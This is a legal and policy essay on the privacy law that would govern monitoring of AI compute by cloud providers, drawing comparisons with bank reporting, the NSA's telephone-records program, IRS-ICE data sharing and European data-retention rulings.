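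A judge who found that a provider was a government agent would still have to decide whether its inspection was a search and, if so, whether it was reasonable without a warrant. A regulator would argue, as the city did in *Naperville*, that it was not investigating crimes. That argument would be harder to make for encrypted workloads, because reading someone's code and data is far more intrusive than reading their electricity meter.

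### From an automatic flag to a human reader

If providers voluntarily scan for suspicious training runs and their software flags one, the private search doctrine lets officials learn only what the company has already learned. Courts disagree about how the doctrine applies when no employee has looked at the flagged material.

In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that the government exceeded its authority by viewing files that Google's software had flagged but nobody at Google had seen. The Tenth Circuit had reached a similar result in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), about an email that AOL had not examined. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree. In *Miller*, the Sixth Circuit found Google's matching so reliable that an official who opened the files would learn nothing new.

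That reasoning does not apply well to AI training. A digital fingerprint identifies a known image, while a workload classifier only estimates the likelihood that a chip is training something. An official who opened the files behind a classifier's flag would learn much that the flag had not revealed, including whether there was any reason for suspicion. The customer should therefore win under both *Miller* and *Wilson*.

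Lu points out that under the doctrine, if providers want officials to be able to use a flag, an employee should review the customer's work before the company passes it on, and the company needs its own business reason for the review. The doctrine limits what officials may see, but it can also encourage companies to read more of their customers' work. Officials could avoid the problem by getting a warrant, but that requires probable cause, and training a model is not a crime.

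### Whether encryption makes privacy reasonable

A customer who encrypts her data clearly expects privacy, but when Lu wrote, courts had not settled whether the law must accept that expectation as reasonable for data in the cloud. Lu compares encryption to locking a briefcase. One federal court had likened encrypted files to objects in an opaque container. Another found that passwords and encryption supported an expectation of privacy in a laptop, but upheld the search under the third-party doctrine.

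Orin Kerr argued the opposite in 2001. As Lu describes his view, encrypting a message is like writing it in code or in a foreign language, and the Fourth Amendment has not historically protected either. Police who lawfully hold a letter in Latin may translate it, and on this view they may also decipher one in code. Other scholars reply that encryption keeps people out as a lock does, because nobody can guess a modern encryption key the way anyone can learn Latin. Lu adds that the Supreme Court has since become more willing to treat digital data differently from physical objects. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Court required a warrant to search the phone of someone under arrest because phones hold so much sensitive information.

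The comparison with a lock does not fully answer Kerr's argument. A house is protected whether or not its owner locks the door, so the lock can't be the source of the protection. The customer has a stronger argument that the files are her private papers, kept in storage she controls. Kerr accepted such a right in his 2026 *Chatrie* brief, which described a "virtual private locker." Under this argument, encryption is evidence that she kept control, but a customer who never turned it on would still have a claim. Kerr's older view would matter most if officials already held the encrypted files lawfully and later found a way to read them.

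Encryption helps more clearly against the third-party doctrine, because a customer who uses confidential computing gives the provider no readable content. Lu expects courts to protect the encrypted content but not usage logs or records of compute purchases, which providers need for routine business.

### Consent in the small print

The government could also argue that customers consented to a search when they accepted the provider's terms of service. Lu reports that Kerr, in a 2024 survey of the cases, found the courts divided.

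In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a federal trial court in California held that a user had consented to Microsoft's scan of his OneDrive folders because Microsoft's terms let it open private files to enforce its rules. A Minnesota appeals court reached a similar conclusion in a case about Dropbox, though the state's highest court upheld the result for different reasons.

*United States v. Warshak* (2010) is the leading decision for customers. An internet provider's terms let it access and use individual users' information, but the Sixth Circuit held that users could still reasonably expect their emails to stay private. People often keep Fourth Amendment rights in a physical space that others may enter, as tenants do when a landlord may come in for repairs. The court said a sweeping enough agreement might change the result, but doubted this would happen often.

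In *United States v. DiTomasso* (2014), a New York trial judge took a middle position after considering two companies' policies. The judge found consent where the policy clearly warned that the company would actively assist the police, but not where it only mentioned law enforcement in passing.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google tell cloud customers that they control their own data, and according to Lu, none of the three says it will monitor content for law enforcement. Under *Warshak*, that wording should leave customers' rights intact. But Congress could require every provider to add an explicit warning, and under the reasoning in *DiTomasso*, the warning might count as consent. The best counterargument is that consent must be voluntary, and customers who can't rent chips anywhere without agreeing have no real choice. Even a large developer with lawyers could not negotiate away a term that the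 law required. Kerr, who sides against customers on encryption, supports them here because he thinks terms of service should be irrelevant to consent.

Lu's article came out before the *Chatrie* ruling of June 2026, which strengthens her argument on three points:

- **Expectation of privacy.** The majority's view that stored emails and documents remain the user's own did not depend on encryption.
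- **The third-party doctrine.** Lu's prediction that usage logs would get no protection now looks too cautious, at least for entries that show where someone logged in.
- **Terms of service.** The Court refused to treat switching on a phone service as giving up privacy, so a click on a cloud contract should count for less too.

*Chatrie* gives little support to her argument about government agents, because the police themselves demanded the data from Google. It also does not bear on whether the government can order a provider to write software.

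### Ordering a provider to write the software

A provider that can't read its customer's data would need new software to do so. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would bypass the security of an iPhone a shooter had used. Apple objected that this would violate the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the court never fully resolved the question.

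Lu thinks Apple's argument would work for cloud companies. Courts have treated some computer code as speech since the 1990s. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held that encryption source code can express ideas, though it later withdrew the opinion. The Sixth Circuit agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. Lu adds that a cloud company's encryption is tied to its public promises about privacy, so making the company write a backdoor would force it to contradict itself. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, and she expects a backdoor into every account to fail that test because only a fraction of the data could concern a dangerous model.

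Critics reply that code deserves protection only when it communicates something. Many courts now distinguish expressive code from functional code, and several scholars argue that encryption software can be purely functional. *Bernstein* and *Junger* both arose in an academic setting, where people share code so that others can read it, but a provider that runs a decryption tool inside its own data center isn't using the code to communicate with anyone.

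Lu's point about broken promises is also too broad, because a carmaker that advertises speed could use it to object to a rule requiring speed-limiting software. A cloud company could still tell its customers that it opposed the law and had to obey it. It would have a much better First Amendment claim if the government forbade it to say so. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment may give model algorithms or outputs some protection without ruling out regulation, and a court could well take the same view of decryption tools.

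This is the weakest part of Lu's case, but the government would have difficulties too. *Zauderer*, the lenient test for factual disclosures, is a poor fit for an order to write software. Lu's objection to the breadth of a universal backdoor would also matter under the Fourth Amendment, where a judge must decide whether a search is reasonable.

Nvidia's chips run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so Amazon or Microsoft could not bypass the chips' protection by writing their own. The government would probably have to order Nvidia to weaken that protection, which could expose hospitals and banks that use the same chips.

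Congress could instead forbid providers from offering confidential computing to anyone renting more than, say, 1,000 chips. Nobody would have to write code, so the compelled-speech claim would mostly disappear, but the customer's Fourth Amendment claim over her files would remain. The ban would also make the largest models easier to steal, because their weights would be readable in the memory of rented machines. Heim and colleagues, by contrast, want providers to do more to protect the most advanced models from well-resourced hackers.

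## What bank reports and telephone records became

Compute monitoring is too new for anyone to know how officials will use its records in ten years, but older American databases offer some evidence. The government has collected reports on bank customers since the 1970s, and for more than a decade after 2001 it collected the telephone records of most Americans. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) holds files on nearly every working adult. Officials used all these records for purposes beyond the original plan, and courts and Congress stopped only some of those uses.

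### How banks report their customers

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 lets the Treasury require banks and similar businesses to keep records and send reports to the government. Under the Act and later amendments, a bank must check a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and find out who owns a company that opens an account. The bank must then watch for unusual activity.

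Banks file two main kinds of report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. A *currency transaction report* is automatic when someone deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. A *suspicious activity report* depends on the bank's judgment. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a bank must file one on transactions of $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect a crime or an attempt to evade the Act. It must also file one if a transaction doesn't fit the customer's usual behavior and the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

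A bank may not tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report, and the customer can't sue the bank for filing it. But failing to report can be very expensive. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, nearly all on TD Bank. So banks have good reason to report when in doubt. A compute provider required to flag unusual customers would have the same incentive, and a lot of honest research looks unusual.

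About 335,000 filers, including banks, other businesses and individuals, sent FinCEN almost 29 million reports in fiscal 2025. Of these, 21.5 million were currency transaction reports and 4.8 million were suspicious activity reports. The rest fell into smaller categories, such as reports on foreign accounts.

Inflation accounts for much of that volume. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never raised it. regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) summarizes a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. According to the study, a threshold adjusted for inflation would have been $72,880 in 2023, and would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Without any new law, the reporting duty came to cover about ten times as many transactions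 as it would have under an adjusted threshold. A compute threshold fixed in FLOP will also cover more people as computing gets cheaper.

Raising dollar thresholds reduces reports based on suspicion less than it reduces cash reports. GAO reported in 2020 that doubling both thresholds would have cut cash reports by 65% in 2018, but suspicious activity reports by only 21%. FinCEN has also lowered a threshold. In March 2025 it temporarily reduced the cash threshold to $200 for money-transfer and check-cashing businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border, to find cartel money.

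### The Supreme Court's ruling of 1974

A bankers' association, a bank, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several depositors challenged the Act soon after it passed. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three.

Justice Rehnquist's majority opinion treated keeping records and reporting them as separate questions. It held that making a bank keep copies of its customers' checks was not a search, because the government still needed legal process to see them. Relying partly on *Morton Salt*, the Court also held that requiring banks to report large cash transactions did not violate the banks' own rights. It did not decide whether those reports violated the depositors' rights, because none of the depositors had claimed to have made a transaction of more than $10,000. The ACLU feared that the government would use bank records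 to identify its members, but the Court called that claim premature. Two years later, in *Miller*, the Court rejected a depositor's claim about his own records.

The majority needed the votes of Justice Powell and Justice Blackmun, who joined Powell's opinion. Powell accepted the rule as it stood, but warned that bank records can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs, and that "at some point" government intrusion would threaten legitimate expectations of privacy. He thought a significant extension of the reporting duty would raise difficult constitutional questions. Since then, inflation has reduced the threshold to about a seventh of its original value, and Congress has added suspicious activity reports. The Court has never decided whether the system now intrudes to the degree Powell warned about.

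Justice Douglas, in dissent, wrote that "a person is defined by the checks he writes", because they show his doctors, lawyers, political allies and religion. Thirty-six years later, in *Maynard*, Judge Ginsburg made a similar argument about a month of driving.

### Who searches the reports

FinCEN gives 464 federal, state and local agencies access to its search tool, and it trained 15,300 users in fiscal 2025. Officials don't need a warrant to use the tool, and they can import lists of names, identification numbers and addresses into it. Users ran 2.52 million searches with it that year, and some federal agencies ran another 61.38 million through their own systems. The total is more than two searches for every report filed that year, although some of the searches in agencies' own systems are presumably automatic.

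Much less is known about how many reports are useful. GAO counted roughly 167 million cash reports between fiscal 2014 and 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them, or 9 million, in FinCEN's portal. That figure probably understates their use, because the portal handled only 4% of all searches in 2025. Even so, it suggests that investigators never looked at most of the reports. GAO also found in 2022 that law enforcement agencies largely did not record how they used bank reports or whether the reports affected a case, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022). Anthony (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, accuses FinCEN of breaking the law by still not publishing all the data needed to evaluate the Act.

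### The crimes that bank reports help solve

Bank reports help catch serious criminals. The FBI arrested 5,957 people linked to the reports in fiscal 2025, and courts convicted 2,795. Nearly half of the active investigations in its organized-crime drug program were linked to the reports, as were 15% of those in its international terrorism program. IRS criminal investigators searched the reports in 94% of their cases. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* quotes their chief, Guy Ficco, calling the data "often the first signal that something isn't right."

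A link between a case and a bank report does not prove that the report mattered, since the suspect may simply have deposited a lot of cash. The share of cases that began with a report is better evidence. For IRS investigators, that share was 11.7% in fiscal 2025, and nearly nine in ten of those cases began with a suspicious activity report. The reports therefore contribute substantially, particularly to investigating crimes that no victim reports.

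In 2012 a bank asked Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, about his large cash withdrawals, and he began taking out less than $10,000 at a time. Investigators noticed the change and eventually learned that he was paying a man he had sexually abused when the man was a boy. It was too late to prosecute Hastert for the abuse, but he went to prison for evading the rule that banks report cash withdrawals over $10,000. Nobody had named him as a suspect before the bank questioned him, so a system that required a suspect before collecting records would have missed him.

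Officials have also misused the reports. In 2018 an IRS analyst, John Fry, looked up reports on Michael Cohen, President Trump's personal lawyer, and leaked them. He later pleaded guilty. Republican Representative Jim Jordan said in 2024 that after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, FinCEN had sent banks material suggesting they search payment messages for terms such as "Trump" and "MAGA". These are few incidents for a system with tens of millions of searches a year, but customers rarely learn that a report about them exists, so they can rarely complain.

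### A register of company owners

The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, extended financial reporting from banks to companies. Criminals often hide money behind companies whose owners are secret, so the Act made most small and midsize companies tell FinCEN who controlled them or owned at least 25% of them. Law enforcement, intelligence and national security agencies could consult the register, which was closed to the public. The biologist and her brother from the earlier example would probably have had to register.

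Small businesses challenged the Corporate Transparency Act, and a federal trial court held that Congress had no power to pass it. The appeals court in Atlanta reversed, as Orrick's *Eleventh Circuit upholds Corporate Transparency Act reporting rules* (2026) explains. The appeals court found that the Act regulates commerce and does not violate the Fourth Amendment. The challengers had argued that the Act was invalid in every application. JD Supra's *The Eleventh Circuit Upholds the CTA, But the Compliance Picture Remains Unsettled* notes that a company could still sue over how the Act applies to its own facts.

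By then, the Trump administration had already removed most of the register's purpose. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted American companies and owners, which excused more than 99% of the companies that previously had to report. *What Happened to FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act?* (Titens, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a final version of the exemption was at the White House budget office, and two petitions asked the Supreme Court to review the Act. It also describes bills in both houses of Congress that would write the exemption into law and give FinCEN 90 days to delete the data already collected on Americans.

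The register's history shows that an administration can scale back a collection program, but that ending collection doesn't remove the files already collected. Scaling back also carries risks. GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026) points out that secret ownership attracts criminals, and GAO asked the Treasury to plan for the gaps the exemption had left. Another 2026 GAO report found that FinCEN had begun annual audits of the four agencies in its pilot program, but had not specified what kind of violation would end an agency's access to the register.

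### From one telephone number to 420,000

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk in late 2001, after the September 11 attacks. At first it relied on the president's authority. From 2006 it used orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. The court issued them under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The government argued that everyone's call records were relevant, because analysts could find terrorists' calls only if they had the full set. The public learned of the program in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it.

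Telephone companies sent the NSA new records every day. Each record contained both phone numbers and the date, time and length of the call, but nothing that anyone said. The NSA then used *contact chaining*, which the *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) explains in detail. The report is by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency.

1. One of 22 designated officials decides that there is reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, that a telephone number is associated with a terrorist group. This number is called the *seed*.
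2. An analyst retrieves the numbers that have been in contact with the seed. This is the first *hop*.
3. The analyst can then retrieve the contacts of those numbers, and finally the contacts of those contacts.

The board supposed that each number has 75 contacts that have not already appeared. The three hops then reach

$$75, \qquad 75^2 = 5{,}625, \qquad 75^3 = 421{,}875$$

telephone numbers. Officials had found a reason to suspect only the seed.

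In 2012 the NSA used around 300 seeds, which by the same arithmetic would bring in more than 120 million phone numbers. That estimate is probably too high, since friends and colleagues share many contacts, but the true figure could still be very large.

The rules were stricter for the main database of call records than for the results of searching it. In late 2012 the court let the NSA run these searches automatically and put the results in a database called the *corporate store*. Analysts could search this store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, without suspecting the person they looked up, and combine its contents with other data. The NSA had to delete ordinary call records after five years but could keep search results longer. The court required an audit trail for searches of the main database but not for searches of the corporate store. A person three hops from a suspect could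 therefore lose all three protections without having done anything suspicious.

The NSA had also broken the first rule. In January 2009, government lawyers learned that the agency's software was comparing new call records with a list of nearly 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had the required approval. The NSA had built the list before the court's rules existed and kept using it afterwards.

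### What the board found

The board found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years it had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The program was more useful for finding extra contacts of known suspects, though the FBI could usually find them by other means. It was also useful for showing that foreign plots had no American connection, but the board doubted that this justified collecting everyone's records.

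The board also found no significant intentional misuse, and it blamed the violations on the program's size and technical complexity. It still considered the harm to privacy serious, because the records could reveal intimate details and people might stop calling journalists or advocacy groups. Three of the five members concluded that section 215 did not authorize the program and that the government should end it. The other two, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed on both points.

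These findings make it harder to defend compute monitoring by pointing to a rare catastrophe. The telephone program had the same kind of justification, and the board still asked for evidence that it worked. A compute program has one advantage in detection, since a large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks, while a terrorist's call looks much like any other.

### *ACLU v. Clapper* and the 2015 reform

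The ACLU, a customer of one of the telephone companies, sued. In May 2015 the federal appeals court in New York ruled that section 215 did not authorize the program, but did not decide whether the program was constitutional, according to Justia's *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015). The court also rejected the government's idea of relevance, in a passage quoted in Steptoe's *Second Circuit Declares NSA's Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful*. It said that most of the records had no direct relevance to any investigation, and that the government wanted them because they might prove useful "at some unknown time in the future". An agency that kept a record of every cloud customer in case one later trained a dangerous model would be making much the same argument.

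In a concurrence to *ACLU v. Clapper*, Judge Sack pointed out that Congress could in effect overrule the decision, because the decision interpreted a statute. Congress instead passed the USA FREEDOM Act on June 2, 2015. Under the Act, the telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to request them using a specific term, such as a telephone number, that it reasonably suspected was associated with terrorism. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board notes that the Act also reduced the number of hops from three to two. If each number has 75 contacts, as the board assumes, that cuts the numbers reached at the last hop from about 420,000 to 5,625.

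Under the new system, the NSA still received more than 500 million call records in 2017, including duplicates, from orders covering 40 targets. FCW, a trade publication on government technology, reported that companies sometimes supplied inaccurate information about the first hop, meaning a target's direct contacts. If the data wrongly showed that a target had spoken to someone, the NSA received the records of that person's contacts, which it had no right to see. The NSA suspended the program in early 2019, and the legal authority expired in 2020. Leaving records with companies gave the government far less data to search at will, but it also made the program depend on data whose accuracy the government could not check.

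### Tax records and immigration enforcement

The tax case tests whether a legal limit on how data is used holds when a government badly wants to use the data for something else. After the Watergate scandal, Congress made tax returns confidential, with a list of exceptions. One lets the IRS give certain information to officials investigating crimes unrelated to tax. The request must include the taxpayer's name and address. The officials must be "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation and may use the information only for that investigation.

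In 2025 the IRS and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed to share data under this exception. ICE then asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS sent back 47,289, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). The IRS made about 90% of the matches by comparing names and taxpayer numbers, without checking the address ICE had supplied. The address field only had to include a five- or nine-digit number. Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses* quotes a judge as saying that "Don't Care 12345" would have been enough.

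The courts distinguished the written agreement from what the agencies did:

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| November 21, 2025 | Federal trial court in Washington | Stopped the IRS from sharing data except in strict compliance with the statute |
| February 5, 2026 | Federal trial court in Massachusetts | Barred ICE and its parent department from using data they had already received |
| February 24, 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to block the written agreement, because the statute lets the IRS disclose addresses after a proper request |
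| September 8, 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld the November order, because the way the agencies exchanged data probably broke the law |

In the November case, *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), a nonprofit that gives tax advice to low-income people, a small-business association and two unions sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The government told the judge that one ICE employee had received all of the roughly 47,000 responses. That employee could hardly have been directly engaged in so many investigations.

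FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports that the September ruling said the exchange "indisputably contravenes" the statute and included a reminder to officials that willful disclosure can lead to civil and criminal penalties. On October 7, the federal appeals court in Boston heard the government's appeal of the Massachusetts order. According to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*, the judges suggested that the government's reading could let it target nearly anyone's tax returns.

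The courts enforced the limit, but only after ICE had the addresses. They could do so because Congress had written conditions that a judge could check, such as the address requirement, and because organizations were willing to sue. California's instruction to "strongly consider" certain risks before sharing an incident report would give a judge much less to enforce. The courts also did not object to the new purpose itself. The February 24 ruling lets the IRS answer ICE's requests if they are complete and come from the right officials.

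### What made the records useful for surveillance

Five features turned these records into a surveillance capability:

1. A common identifier let officials connect one record with another. Telephone numbers made contact chaining possible, and taxpayer numbers let the IRS match ICE's list against its own files.
2. Officials kept the records for years, so they could look into the past of someone who had only just attracted their attention.
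3. They could search without a named suspect, as in the corporate store, or with so many names that nobody had considered each one individually.
4. Many people could search. FinCEN's 464 agencies are the clearest case.
5. Officials gained new permitted uses. The Bank Secrecy Act originally served criminal, tax and regulatory investigations, and Congress added intelligence work against terrorism in 2001.

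A database doesn't need all five to be dangerous. The telephone program had relatively few users, and ICE's request named every person it covered. The common identifier probably matters most, because without it officials would have to connect the records by hand. The Commerce Department's decision not to collect national identification numbers in its 2024 cloud proposal was therefore a real protection, although email addresses, telephone numbers and payment details can often link records too, but less reliably.

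Compute records already share some of the other features of bank reports and telephone records. Companies must keep some export files for five years, and the state laws set no date for deleting incident reports. A workload classifier searches without a named suspect when it scans all of a provider's customers for AI training. Far fewer officials can see compute records than bank reports, but the state laws allow wide sharing, and lawmakers could easily add new uses.

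### How many people the records cover

The biggest difference is scale, and it depends heavily on which compute rule a government chooses.

| Records | Whom they cover |
|---|---|
| NSA call records, until 2015 | Most Americans |
| Bank reports | The subjects of almost 29 million reports a year |
| Cloud identity checks, as proposed in 2024 | Every customer of American cloud companies, probably millions |
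| A register of clusters above 16 H100s | Perhaps 4,000 to 40,000 clusters worldwide, outside the five largest owners |
| California's and New York's reporting laws | A handful of developers, and any users whom their reports describe |

If each of 40,000 clusters had ten people on file, the register would name 400,000 people, slightly fewer than the NSA could reach from one seed.

Scale also affects what officials can do with the links between people. A call record always connects two telephone numbers, while a cloud record mainly connects a customer with a provider. Officials could still link customers through shared accounts, investors or payments, but only if both people are in the files. Suppose that each person has 75 contacts, and a register covers a fraction $p$ of the population. If the contacts were a random sample of the population, about $75p$ of them would be in the register,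 and three hops would reach about

$$(75p)^3 \text{ people.}$$

For a register of one American in 1,000, that is close to zero. The chain grows from one hop to the next only if $p$ is greater than $1/75$, or about 1.3% of Americans (roughly 4.5 million people). Checks on every cloud customer could cover more people than that, but a register of large training runs would cover far fewer.

However, AI researchers tend to know other AI researchers, so their contacts are not a random sample. If 20 of a researcher's 75 contacts were in the register, three hops could reach up to 8,000 people, which might be most of her field. A high compute threshold would keep the general public out of the files, but it would protect the specialists who remain in them much less.

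## European courts on keeping and analysing records in bulk

European courts ask whether a law on keeping, combining or analyzing personal records interferes with a right, which it nearly always does, and whether the government can justify the interference. An American who objects to being in a register, by contrast, must usually show that the government searched her.

Three courts matter here. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applies the German constitution. The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets EU law, including a Charter of Fundamental Rights that protects private life and personal data in separate articles. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg belongs to the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, and hears complaints against the Council's 46 member states.

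All three use a version of the *proportionality test*. An interference must have a clear basis in law and a legitimate aim. It must be suitable, meaning that it helps achieve the aim, and necessary, meaning that nothing less intrusive would work as well. Its benefits must also outweigh the harm to the people it affects.

### The West German census

West Germany planned a national census for 1983. Residents would have had to state their religion, qualifications, job, rent, and commuting time, or face a fine.

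The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) upheld the census questions but struck down three rules on sharing the answers. The rules would have let local authorities use the answers to correct their registers of residents, and let census offices send individual records, without names, to ministries and municipalities. The judges thought officials could easily identify people from these records.

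Computers can store data indefinitely and compare it with other files in seconds, so the judges concluded that it can "no longer be assumed that any data is insignificant." How much a record matters depends on what the state can link it to. The judges also warned that people may stay away from a protest if they expect the authorities to record who attends. From these concerns they derived a right to *informational self-determination*, under which people decide in principle who may have their data and for what purpose, although a law can override their decision for an important public interest.

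If the state collects named data to carry out its functions, the legislature must state the purpose precisely, and officials can't store the data for purposes not yet defined. Statistical data can serve open-ended purposes, but the state must keep names and identification numbers separate from the answers and delete those identifiers as soon as possible. A register that helped officials inspect AI developers would fall under the stricter rule for named data. The judges added that they would have viewed even the census questions differently if a uniform personal identifier had let officials link the answers to other files.

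### Telephone and internet records

A 2006 EU directive required telephone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications for between six months and two years, so that police could use them against serious crime. The records covered who contacted whom, when, for how long and with what equipment, and where a mobile phone was at the start of a call. They did not include the content of the communications. An Irish campaign group challenged the rules, as did more than 11,000 people in Austria.

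In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union declared invalid the Data Retention Directive, which required telecoms companies to keep records of their customers' communications. The court found that these records, "taken as a whole", could reveal a person's habits, movements and relationships. It held that making companies keep them interfered with the right to privacy, even if the information was not sensitive and nobody suffered as a result. Giving officials access to the records was a further interference.

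Fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, and the records were useful for it even though criminals could communicate anonymously. The directive failed on necessity:

- It covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to crime and those with a professional duty of secrecy.
- It set no objective limits on who could see the records or for which crimes, and no court or independent body had to approve access.
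- It treated every type of record alike and gave no objective basis for choosing a period between six months and two years.
- It didn't ensure that companies destroyed the records afterwards, or kept them inside the EU, where an independent authority could supervise them.

Several countries kept similar laws. Tele2, a Swedish telephone company, stopped storing the data after the earlier ruling, and its regulator ordered it to resume. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court of Justice held that member states could not make companies keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. Marco Mauer explains in *The Unbearable Lightness of Interfering with the Right to Privacy* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that a legislature needs objective evidence of a link between the data and an offense, and that an independent body must authorize access beforehand.

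Some governments complained that they had lost an essential tool. In 2020 the court ruled on French, Belgian and British laws, in cases that included one by the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) lists what states may still require:

| Records | When companies may have to keep them |
|---|---|
| Everyone's traffic and location data | During a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable", for a limited but renewable period, subject to independent review |
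| Traffic and location data for particular groups or places | To fight serious crime, for a limited period, if the state selects them by objective and non-discriminatory criteria |
| IP addresses of everyone's connections | For no longer than strictly necessary |
| Everyone's civil identity, such as names | With no specific time limit |

Statewatch's *Bulk data interception retention judgments of the CJEU* argues that the national-security exception turned the *Tele2* principle into "a mirage", because governments can renew their orders. But the court refused to extend the exception to ordinary policing. In 2022 it considered the case of Graham Dwyer, an Irishman serving a life sentence for murder who objected to the use of his phone data. Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of EU reaffirms prohibition of general and indiscriminate retention* reports that the court upheld the ban on general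 retention even for serious crimes.

### The 2024 ruling on IP addresses

La Quadrature du Net and three other groups also challenged the French system for catching people who share copyrighted files. It works as follows:

1. Organizations representing copyright holders collect the IP addresses of people who share files.
2. Hadopi, the French anti-piracy authority, asks internet providers which customers were using those addresses. It sends several million automated requests a year.
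3. Hadopi warns the customer, and warns again after a second offense.
4. After a third offense, it can refer the customer to prosecutors.

In 2020 the court had called the general retention of IP addresses a serious interference, because officials could use them to trace everything a person did online. Only fighting serious crime or protecting national security could justify such retention. File sharing is usually a minor offense, so Hadopi seemed likely to lose.

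In *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), the full Court of Justice of the European Union allowed France's system for identifying suspected online copyright infringers by IP address to continue under conditions. The court reasoned that an IP address reveals little if nobody can combine it with other data. Keeping the addresses is therefore not a *serious* interference with fundamental rights if the law rules out such combinations, and fighting any crime can then justify it.

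eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* sets out what this requires. Providers must keep names, IP addresses, other traffic data and location data in "genuinely watertight" separation. They may link an address to a name only through a technical process that preserves the separation, and a public authority other than the one seeking the data must check the system regularly. Hadopi's officials may use the addresses only to identify suspects and take measures against them. They can't trace what else the suspects did online.

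By the third offense, Hadopi may know the titles of several files, which could reveal someone's politics or sexuality. A court or independent body must therefore give approval before officials link the titles to the person's name, and software can't make that decision alone.

La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) calls the ruling "a major U-turn" that ended online anonymity. Mauer objects that once the judges decide an interference isn't serious, they no longer weigh it against its benefits. They also didn't consider a "quick freeze", in which a company preserves data only after the authorities ask. The digital-rights network EDRi, in *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025), doubts that internet providers separate their data this strictly and fears that governments will ignore the condition. It also points out that police now have a reason to describe a request as harmless, since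 that spares them a judge's review.

The critics are right that the court retreated, but the ruling also addresses the combining of records. A law that lets companies store data in a way that makes profiling easy fails the new test, even if no official has ever built a profile. The test restricts a surveillance capability more directly than *Chatrie* does, provided that someone competent checks that the records are kept separate.

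The next test may be a new EU retention law, which EDRi expected the European Commission to propose in 2026.

### Police software in Hesse

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought software from the American company Palantir and named it hessenDATA. It searched three police databases at once, along with other material such as telephone records and data from seized phones. By late 2022, 2,099 people had access, and police used it in around 14,000 cases a year. The state government said that police had missed warnings of serious crimes because their databases were separate, and cited the murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU.

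In *Automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court held that automatically analysing data the police already hold is a separate interference that may need its own justification. Software can produce profiles that no detective could, whereas purpose limitation, the rule that ties data to the purpose for which officials collected it, dates from a time when people compared files by hand and could compare only a limited number.

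How strong a justification police need depends on what the law allows the software to do. If it can build detailed profiles of people's movements or relationships, police need specific facts that point to a danger to life, liberty or something equally weighty. If it can find only what officers could have found more slowly by hand, it may be enough to use the data for the purpose it was collected for. A legislature can therefore bring its law under a more lenient test by limiting which databases the software searches, how many officers use it and how long it keeps the data. It can also require each search to start from a known fact instead of looking for statistical patterns, and it can ban self-learning systems.

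Hesse's law, and a similar one in Hamburg, set almost no such limits and let police use the software before any specific danger existed. The judges struck down that part of Hamburg's law and gave Hesse until September 30, 2023 to replace its own. In the meantime, Hesse's police could run preventive analyses only if they suspected a particularly serious crime and expected similar ones that would threaten lives or the state. They also had to give written reasons each time. Police kept the power to analyze data to avert a specific danger.

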